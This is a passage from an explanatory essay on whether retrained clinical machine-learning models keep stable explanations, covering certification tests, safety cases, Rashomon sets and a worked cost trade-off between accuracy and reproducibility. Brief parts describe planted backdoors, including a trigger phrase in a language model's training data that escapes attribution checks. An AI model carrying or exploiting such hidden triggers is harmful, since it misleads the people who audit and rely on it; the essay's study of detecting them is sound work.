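where φ is the model's list of weights or attributions and φ⁰ is an approved reference list. They set the limit at 0.20. Suppose the old mortality model's only nonzero weight is 6, for lactate. With the planted weight of 8 for the sensor, the list goes from (6, 0) to (6, 8), the cosine similarity is 0.6 and *S* is 0.4, twice the limit.

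A SHAP ranking would miss this because the sensor feature is at its average for every patient in the test records, so it would get no credit in either version. Shakhovska and colleagues met the same problem when they planted a trigger phrase in a language model's training data. The phrase controlled the model's output almost every time, but attributions computed on ordinary texts did not reveal this. The theorem therefore supports inspecting a model's internal structure, but only weakly supports certifying the explanations that users see.

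The theorem also assumes that the tester looks only at outputs for records sampled from the test population. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that closed systems, whose weights outsiders cannot read, cannot be certified against this kind of failure under the theorem's conditions. Those conditions exclude a test that is often easy to run, in which the tester enters an invented patient with *v* set to 1 and sees the score jump, without access to the weights.

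### Do the experiments concern retraining?

Most of the paper's experiments put a model under stress, through drift, scarce data, tampering or weaker hardware. In the main one, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict which messages on the Telegram network would be widely forwarded. They trained it on messages from January 2026 and tested it on each month up to May. These are the January results:

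| Training messages | Accuracy | Coverage (at least 0.88 needed) | Explanation distance *S* (at most 0.20 allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.724 | 0.906 | 0.33 |
| 1,200 | 0.791 | 0.926 | 0.238 |
| 2,400 | 0.835 | 0.933 | 0.18 |
| 4,000 | 0.867 | 0.953 | 0.128 |

Each row required a new fit, so *S* compares separately trained models. With 300 or 1,200 messages, the classifier passes the coverage test but fails the explanation test, which supports running both tests. Scarce data also made SHAP explanations less stable for five kinds of model, though not always by enough to fail. Cutting the messages from 4,000 to 300 gave a distance of 0.14 for logistic regression (within the limit), 0.28 for a neural network, and 0.32 to 0.33 for three kinds of boosted trees.

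This is only indirect evidence about a hospital's updates. A scheduled update usually adds records instead of removing most of them. Accuracy also fell along with explanation stability, so this is not a case of equally accurate models with different explanations. None of the main experiments isolates the effect of changing the seed or of a scheduled refit on newer data.

The results on drift are even less informative. Shakhovska and colleagues report that explanation stability barely changed over the months, while coverage fell. But *S* compares the classifier's weights, and they did not retrain the classifier after January, so for a given number of training messages *S* is exactly the same in every month. To find out whether drift changes the explanation, they would have had to refit the classifier on the later messages.

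One of the tests resembles a common type of update, in which developers shrink a trained model by removing its smallest weights. Under EASA's guidance, developers should assess how this affects the model's behaviour. When Shakhovska and colleagues removed 70% of the classifier's weights, coverage was still acceptable at 0.88, but *S* rose to 0.26, which a developer who checked only coverage would have missed.

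The limit of 0.20 looks too loose for a regulator to adopt. In another test, the researchers planted a rare cue in the Telegram training data so that an attacker could make almost any message look likely to spread. At the strongest setting, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, and accuracy on similarly altered data rose from 0.73 to 0.89. *S* rose from 0.10 to 0.18, a useful warning, but the compromised model would still have passed. The retrained mortality model whose attributions had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the old ones would also have passed, with an *S* of 0.05, even though one of its top three risk factors had changed.

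### Where a retraining test would enter a safety case

Regulators who do not require stable explanations may still accept evidence about them as part of a safety case. The best-known method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the wider system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and an argument pattern that links it to a safety claim.

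AMLAS safety requirements always cover performance and robustness. A developer can add others, such as interpretability, but has to link them to safety. For the mortality model, the link might be that nurses learn to spot bad scores from the listed risk factors, and that an unexpected change in the list could lead them to trust a score they should question. Without such a link, explanation stability may be convenient for reviewers but does not belong in the safety argument.

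If the link holds, the requirement belongs in the second stage. The developer's choice of training method, including any penalty or ensemble meant to keep explanations stable, belongs in the fourth. The retraining test is verification evidence, so it belongs in the fifth. For a new version, the developer would normally return to the third stage, because the data have changed.

The York researchers' later BIG Argument (2025) places such a case inside a larger one that is balanced (it considers ethical matters such as privacy and fairness alongside safety), integrated (it connects the social and technical evidence) and grounded (it follows established safety practice). AMLAS supplies the part about the machine-learning component. Under this broader approach, a hospital could also present stable explanations as part of being open with patients, even if it could not show that they prevented harm.

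The mortality model's safety case might include the claim that, after a scheduled retraining, at least two of the three main risk factors will be ones the physicians approved. As evidence, the developer could refit the model 100 times on resampled records, with new seeds and newly chosen settings, and compare each SHAP ranking with the approved one. If all 100 refits met the claim and counted as independent trials, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such refits would fail it.

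The weakest assumption is that the next update will resemble those refits. All 100 use records from the same period, so they do not test how the ranking would change with a new treatment or a different mix of patients. The developer could replay the hospital's past updates in order, which would include real drift. But five years of half-yearly updates would give only ten trials, and even if all ten succeeded, by the same calculation the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

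## Choosing between a more accurate and a more reproducible model

A model is reproducible, in the sense used here, if its retrained versions give closely similar explanations. Being able to rebuild the model exactly is not enough. If the hospital's main risk factors are likely to change at the next update, the developer can look for a model whose explanations vary less, though it may be slightly less accurate. Some researchers would accept that loss, some would put accuracy first, and others argue that developers rarely have to choose.

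### The case for the reproducible model

The practical argument is that stable explanations save work, because the physicians' approval carries over and nurses don't have to relearn what a normal explanation looks like. Frequent changes may also make the reviews worse, because a panel that must approve a new list every six months could easily start approving whatever it gets.

Stability also matters for a model that nobody plans to retrain. Suppose physicians approve a list headed by lactate, but half of all seeds would have produced a list headed by oxygen saturation. The approved list may describe this version correctly, but it is weak evidence that the developer's method produces models that rely on sensible features, because the physicians saw the result of only one seed.

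In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) similarly argues that when models are used as measuring instruments, developers should prefer those that give consistent readings across retrainings, even if those models are slightly less accurate. Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer air temperature from partly different sets of sensors. Their errors were similar, even in a later period, but the difference between their readings varied systematically with the temperature. If two thermometers disagreed in this way, people would doubt that both were measuring temperature.

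This argument concerns a model's outputs, not its explanations, and Žliobaitė accepts that an unstable model may still be good for prediction, ranking or decision support. The mortality score can be used for ranking or as a measurement. Nurses who use it to decide whom to check first need only a good ranking. A doctor who sees one patient's score rise from 20% to 30% across a model update is treating it as a measurement, and needs to know that the rise reflects a change in the patient rather than in the model.

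Reproducible models can also make faults easier to find. If a model's main factors normally stay the same after retraining, a sudden change is a reason to investigate. Faults are also easier to find if people can read the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a pneumonia network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine used. Rudin argues that nobody could have missed this in an interpretable model.

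An explanation can be stable because it is uninformative or because the model has learned very little. Stability is therefore valuable only if the model performs well enough and its explanations are faithful to it.

A model can also be reproducibly wrong. One neural network predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. This matched the records, because doctors had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The pattern was correct for predicting deaths under the usual care, but it would be dangerous as a guide to who could safely go home. Like the ink marks in the skin-cancer images, the pattern would probably survive retraining, so a stability test would not flag it, though a physician reading the model might.

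Explanations ought to change when the world does, and a reproducible model makes such changes easier to see. Suppose the average attribution to lactate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04, and a new treatment lowers it by 0.05. The difference between two versions then has a standard deviation of 0.04√2, or about 0.057, from the seeds alone, which is enough to hide the effect of the treatment. If the standard deviation between seeds were only 0.01, that of the difference would be 0.014, and a fall of 0.05 would stand out. This benefit depends on how the developer made the explanations stable, since a penalty on every departure from the old explanation would also suppress part of the real change.

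The hardest objection to answer is that patients get less accurate results every day, while the hospital benefits from stable explanations mainly when it next seeks approval, because a certified model usually stays fixed between approvals. This objection is strong for a device that changes once every five years and much weaker for a model that changes every six months.

### The case for accuracy

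One argument for choosing the more accurate model is that a less accurate one makes more mistakes, and patients suffer the consequences. On this view, anyone who gives up accuracy for stability has to show that patients get something at least as valuable in return.

Supporters of this position point out that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Because of a theory about how breast cancer spread, surgeons spent decades removing as much tissue as they could, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. If medical theories are this unreliable, a model's test results may deserve more trust than a physician's sense that its reasons look right.

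In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that supporters of explainable medical AI overstate its benefits and overlook its drawbacks. Because a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, it can give users a false impression that they know how the model works, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding". Babic and colleagues want regulators to rely more on well-designed clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. They compare such a device to an approved drug, which many physicians prescribe without knowing how its trial worked because they trust the experts who examined the trial.

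Their main criticism is of post-hoc explanations, so it doesn't settle the choice between an unreadable model and a readable one. They think that choice depends on the use. For a network that detects irregular heart rhythms, they think accuracy matters more than understanding. To decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, and they call the loss "the price we pay for procedural fairness". The same reasoning supports stability, although they don't discuss retraining. If an update changed the rules for no medical reason, two patients with the same kidney damage could get different decisions because one applied in May and the other in July.

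The comparison with drugs is less convincing for a model that changes. A drug trial applies to later tablets because they contain the same substance, but a trial of a model covers only the version used in it. If the hospital retrains every six months, the model will change at least once during a one-year trial. The developer could measure each new version's accuracy on stored records, but that wouldn't show how nurses respond to different explanations. If nurses act on the listed risk factors, stable explanations give some reason to expect the trial's results to carry over to later versions.

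Enough testing can justify a model that nobody can interpret, but regulators often don't require that much. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

A model's accuracy on a test set may also differ from its accuracy in use. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending and that needs more than 130 inputs. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 5% of forms with five entries. Typing errors are less of a concern for a hospital that reads its data from electronic records, but it still has to consider how doctors use the score. Doctors may know something that isn't in the records, and they can adjust for it more sensibly if they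 can see which factors the score already includes. The fairest comparison is therefore between staff using one model and staff using the other. A readable model that is half a point less accurate alone could be better in practice, but a trial would have to show that its readability helps.

### The case that developers seldom have to choose

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on tables with meaningful features. For example, a three-rule list based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team find problems in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions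 significantly.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, provide the theory. They define the Rashomon ratio as the share of a whole class of models that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

$$\text{Rashomon ratio}=\frac{\text{volume of the Rashomon set}}{\text{volume of the model class}}$$

If the class is finite and every model counts equally, each volume is just a number of models.

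A simplified calculation shows why a higher ratio of good models to all models makes it more likely that at least one good model is readable. Suppose one model in a million is good, and five million are simple enough to read. If the good models were scattered at random, the chance that no readable model was good would be about *e*⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If only one model in a billion were good, that chance would be 99.5%. Real models aren't scattered at random, so Semenova and colleagues instead assume that simple models can closely approximate more complex ones. They prove that when this holds, some simple model is about as accurate as the best model.

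The Rashomon ratio is usually hard to measure, so they suggest running several standard methods, such as logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network. If the methods all perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is probably worth searching for a readable model. This is only a hint, because methods can also perform alike for other reasons.

They also tested decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 datasets. In every dataset, added complexity reduced the error at first, but beyond some point the error barely improved, while good models became a smaller share of the class. That point was often a good level of complexity to choose. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) extends Rudin's argument about noisy outcomes: a developer who suspects some noise can expect simpler models to do well,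 without knowing how much noise there is.

A readable model isn't necessarily reproducible, however. Semenova and colleagues state that the Rashomon ratio does not depend on whether an algorithm gives similar results when the data change. Rudin acknowledges that having many good models can make an algorithm unstable, but calls this "not necessarily a bad thing", because experts can pick the model they find easiest to interpret. That is reasonable if a hospital chooses a model once, but if it chooses again every six months, it also needs a rule for keeping each new model similar to the previous one.

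Researchers often count models as "equally good" if their accuracy is within one to three percentage points of the best. Over a million decisions, that allows 10,000 to 30,000 extra errors. Anyone who considers lost accuracy a harm will want to know who chose the tolerance and why. Foundation models have recently outperformed additive models on tabular benchmarks, so some developers will find no interpretable model within a strict tolerance.

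Equally accurate models can also give the same person different results. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports a Rashomon set of more than two million decision trees in which, for about 52% of cases, at least one tree disagreed with another. Adding trees to the set can never lower this share, and two trees picked at random would normally disagree much less often. Still, a developer who switches to a more stable model of equal accuracy changes some people's results and should identify the people affected.

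### What a varied set of models offers

A developer can keep the other good models. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found both an advantage and a risk in doing so. The advantage is that if the model in use turns out to be faulty, the developer can switch to another without retraining.

A replacement helps only if it behaves differently where the first model fails. Let *L* be a model's error rate on the troublesome cases and *H* the share of those cases on which two models, *f* and *g*, disagree. Then

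$$|L(f)-L(g)|\le H(f,g)$$

If the models disagree on 3% of these cases, switching can lower the error rate by at most three percentage points. Hsu and colleagues tested this with decision trees by altering inputs so that the most accurate tree would misclassify them. The trees whose predictions on unaltered inputs differed most from that tree's tended to be the most accurate on the altered ones.

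This result is a problem for a hospital that wants stable explanations. If a backup model gives different predictions, its explanations may well differ too, so the physicians' approval of the first model probably won't cover it. The hospital would have to get the backup model and its explanations approved in advance.

Releasing multiple models can compromise privacy because each one gives an attacker more information about the training data. Hsu and colleagues trained sets of trees on 100 records, then tried to reconstruct the records from as many as 200 trees. Reconstruction was more accurate when the trees were more varied. They recommend keeping a varied set inside the organisation and limiting how much of it outsiders see. A developer who wants to prove stability by publishing 100 retrained versions should consider this risk first.

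Hsu and colleagues also show that a Rashomon set changes little when the data change little. Replacing *K* of *n* records can change any model's error rate, and the lowest achievable error, by at most *K*/*n*, so a model that was within ε of the best is still within ε + 2*K*/*n* of the best on the new data. They infer that an institution's choice among good interpretable models is reproducible. However, a hospital normally deploys only one model, and the most accurate one could change even if nearly all the good models stayed in the set after an update.

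The result is more useful as a reason for the hospital to keep the old model, along with its explanations, if that model is still close to the best. But the guarantee is too loose to rely on. Replacing 6% of the records adds 12 percentage points to the permitted gap, which is the wider tolerance Hsu and colleagues used when they found that more than 80% of models remained. Their theorem about drift, by contrast, is very strict. With a tolerance of two points, a rise in the share of women among the patients from 50% to 50.5% would alone use up about all the change the theorem permits. The hospital should instead test the old model on the new records and include it among the candidates at every update.

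### A worked decision

Suppose a hospital group is choosing between two models that decide which patients a specialist sees the same day. On 2,000 test cases, the more accurate model is right 95.0% of the time and the more reproducible one 94.4%. They differ in correctness on 4% of the cases, or 80:

| | Reproducible model right | Reproducible model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model right | 1,854 | 46 |
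| Accurate model wrong | 34 | 66 |

The 12-case gap comes entirely from the 80 cases on which only one model is right. Let *b* and *c* be the counts of 46 and 34, and *n* the number of test cases. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error of the accuracy gap is 0.45 percentage points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of patients would overstate it at 0.71. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.28 to 1.48 points. If the models were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in five.

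The models may still differ in accuracy. If the true gap is 0.6 points, the reproducible model makes 6,000 more errors per million cases. The interval runs from about 2,800 fewer errors to 14,800 more. The group would need about 40,000 test cases to measure the gap to within 0.2 points.

Whether the accuracy gap matters depends on how many extra errors it causes and how much the group saves on reviews in return. Suppose the model handles 50,000 patients between updates, and each new review of its explanations costs $60,000. Suppose also that repeated training shows an update would change the explanations enough to require a review 90% of the time for the more accurate model and 10% of the time for the more reproducible one. The more reproducible model then saves an average of $48,000 per update. It also makes 300 more errors between updates if the gap is 0.6 percentage points, or about 740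 more if the gap is 1.48 points.

| Average harm per extra error | Cost if the gap is 0.6 points | Cost if the gap is 1.48 points | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (a clerk corrects the booking) | $6,000 | $14,800 | Reproducible model |
| $100 (a wasted appointment) | $30,000 | $74,000 | Unclear without more testing |
| $2,000 (delayed treatment) | $600,000 | $1,480,000 | Accurate model |

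At the observed gap, the break-even point is $160 per error. It would rise to about $1,330 if each review included a new trial with nurses and cost $500,000, because the reproducible model would save $400,000 per update. The reproducible model would then be the better choice in the $100 case, even at the larger gap. If the group instead kept the $60,000 review but retrained only once in five years, with the same number of patients per year, the reproducible model would make 3,000 extra errors between reviews and the break-even point would fall to $16. The drop from $160 to $16 shows how much weight to give the objection that a certified model stays fixed between approvals.

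The average harm can also hide differences in the kinds of errors each model makes. Suppose 40 of the accurate model's 100 errors are urgent patients marked as routine, compared with 30 of the reproducible model's 112. If each missed urgent patient costs $1,000 and each false alarm costs $50, the errors cost $43,000 for the accurate model and $34,100 for the reproducible one. The less accurate model would be safer as well as more reproducible, although the difference of ten missed patients could be due to chance.

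The hospital group may not have to use one model for everyone. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines where interpretability reduces accuracy in decisions about donated kidneys. Its system combines two readable models and defers on some hard cases. When both models certified a kidney, the system nearly matched XGBoost. XGBoost was less accurate on the deferred cases, at 0.704, than on the kidneys both models certified. Interpretability reduced accuracy only slightly overall, and the paper estimates that earlier use of the system could have given 1,920 to 2,079 waiting patients a good kidney. The hospital group should likewise compare both of its models with current practice as well as with each other.

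The group could run both models and send the patients on whom they disagree to a nurse. With only two possible labels, exactly one model is wrong in each of these 80 cases. Both models are wrong on another 66, so the combination would beat the accurate model if the nurse got at least 47 of the 80 right. Nurses would have to make about 2,000 extra decisions between updates, though, and the cases that are hardest for the models may also be hard for them. No one would need explanations of the accurate model's decisions any more, but retraining it would still change which patients the nurses saw.

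### An order for the decision

These arguments suggest checking performance first and explanations last. Before testing, the group should set a minimum performance standard for the intended use. It should reject any model that fails this standard, however stable the model's explanations are. The standard should have separate limits for missed urgent patients and false alarms, and for important groups of patients, because an average can easily hide a problem. If all 12 of the reproducible model's extra errors fell among 200 geriatric patients, its accuracy for that group would be six percentage points lower than the other model's.

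Next, the group should check whether the remaining models are close enough in performance. In the example, the largest acceptable gap is

$$\delta^{*}=\frac{(q_A-q_B)\,R}{N\,h}$$

where *q*_A and *q*_B are the chances that an update to the accurate and the reproducible model requires a new review, *R* is the cost of that review, *N* is the number of patients between updates, and *h* is the average harm per extra error. The margin is 4.8 points when an error costs $20, 0.96 points at $100 and 0.05 points at $2,000. The minimum standard should prevent the group from using anything like the full 4.8 points.

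To show that the models are equivalent, the whole interval for the gap has to be below the margin. At $100 per error, the upper limit of 1.48 points is above the margin, so the group hasn't shown equivalence. If the observed gap stayed at 0.6 points, about 12,000 test cases would be enough to show it. Until then, the group should use the more accurate model. The less accurate model is the one that needs justifying, because its errors affect patients while the hospital saves the review costs. For the same reason, someone who answers to patients should approve the margin.

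This step requires a serious attempt at both kinds of model. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) similarly recommends that the developer first fit a transparent model using expert-chosen features, then compare it with a complex model fitted to the same data. The paper also argues that simple models need less data to update after conditions change, but acknowledges that its evidence comes only from high-stakes fields with published tests under changed conditions. If the developer tries 50 complex models and picks the one with the best test score, part of that model's lead is luck, so the final comparison needs fresh test cases.

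The group should use explanations only after that, to choose between the models that remain. The developer should first reject any explanation method that doesn't describe its model faithfully, because otherwise a method that always gave the same explanation would appear the most stable. The group should then prefer the model whose explanations change least when it is retrained on records from the same period. A physician should also check that the stable reasons make sense, since the asthma pattern would pass every test so far. If two models still tie, the one already in use has an advantage, because staff know it and reviewers have approved it.

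If the group chooses the more accurate model despite its unstable explanations, it can still try to stabilise them. Methods such as anchoring each new version to the old one sometimes reduce accuracy only slightly. If the explanations stay unstable, the group should budget for a full review at every update.

### When the order fails

The order relies on performance tests, so it fails when those tests don't resemble actual use. Two models can be equivalent on last year's patients but differ sharply on next year's, for example if they handle a feature differently but that feature never varied in the test data. A physician's objection to a model's reasons may then be the only warning, and the group should investigate it before comparing error rates.

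It also fails when there are too few cases to establish equivalence. A hospital that sees 30 cases of a rare disease a year will never collect 12,000. Choosing the model with the higher test score would then often mean choosing by chance. If the minimum standard is met, the group could reasonably choose the model that experts can check, but it should call this a judgment and not claim that the models are equally accurate.

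Small losses can also add up. If each new version may be half a point worse than the last, ten updates could make the model five points worse without any single update breaking the rule. The group should compare every new version with both the version before it and the best model available at the time.

The formula for the margin assumes that people can put errors and reviews on the same scale. Many would refuse to do that for avoidable deaths, in which case lower review costs can't justify any real loss of accuracy. The margin can also be too small when people have a right to know the rules in advance, as in the dialysis example. An interpretable model may then be right even if its accuracy is below the best by more than the margin, provided it still meets the minimum standard.

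If a system doesn't show explanations to users and no safety claim depends on them, there is little reason to give up accuracy to keep them stable. One example is a network that only sorts X-rays for a radiologist who reads every one, when nobody uses the network's heat maps.
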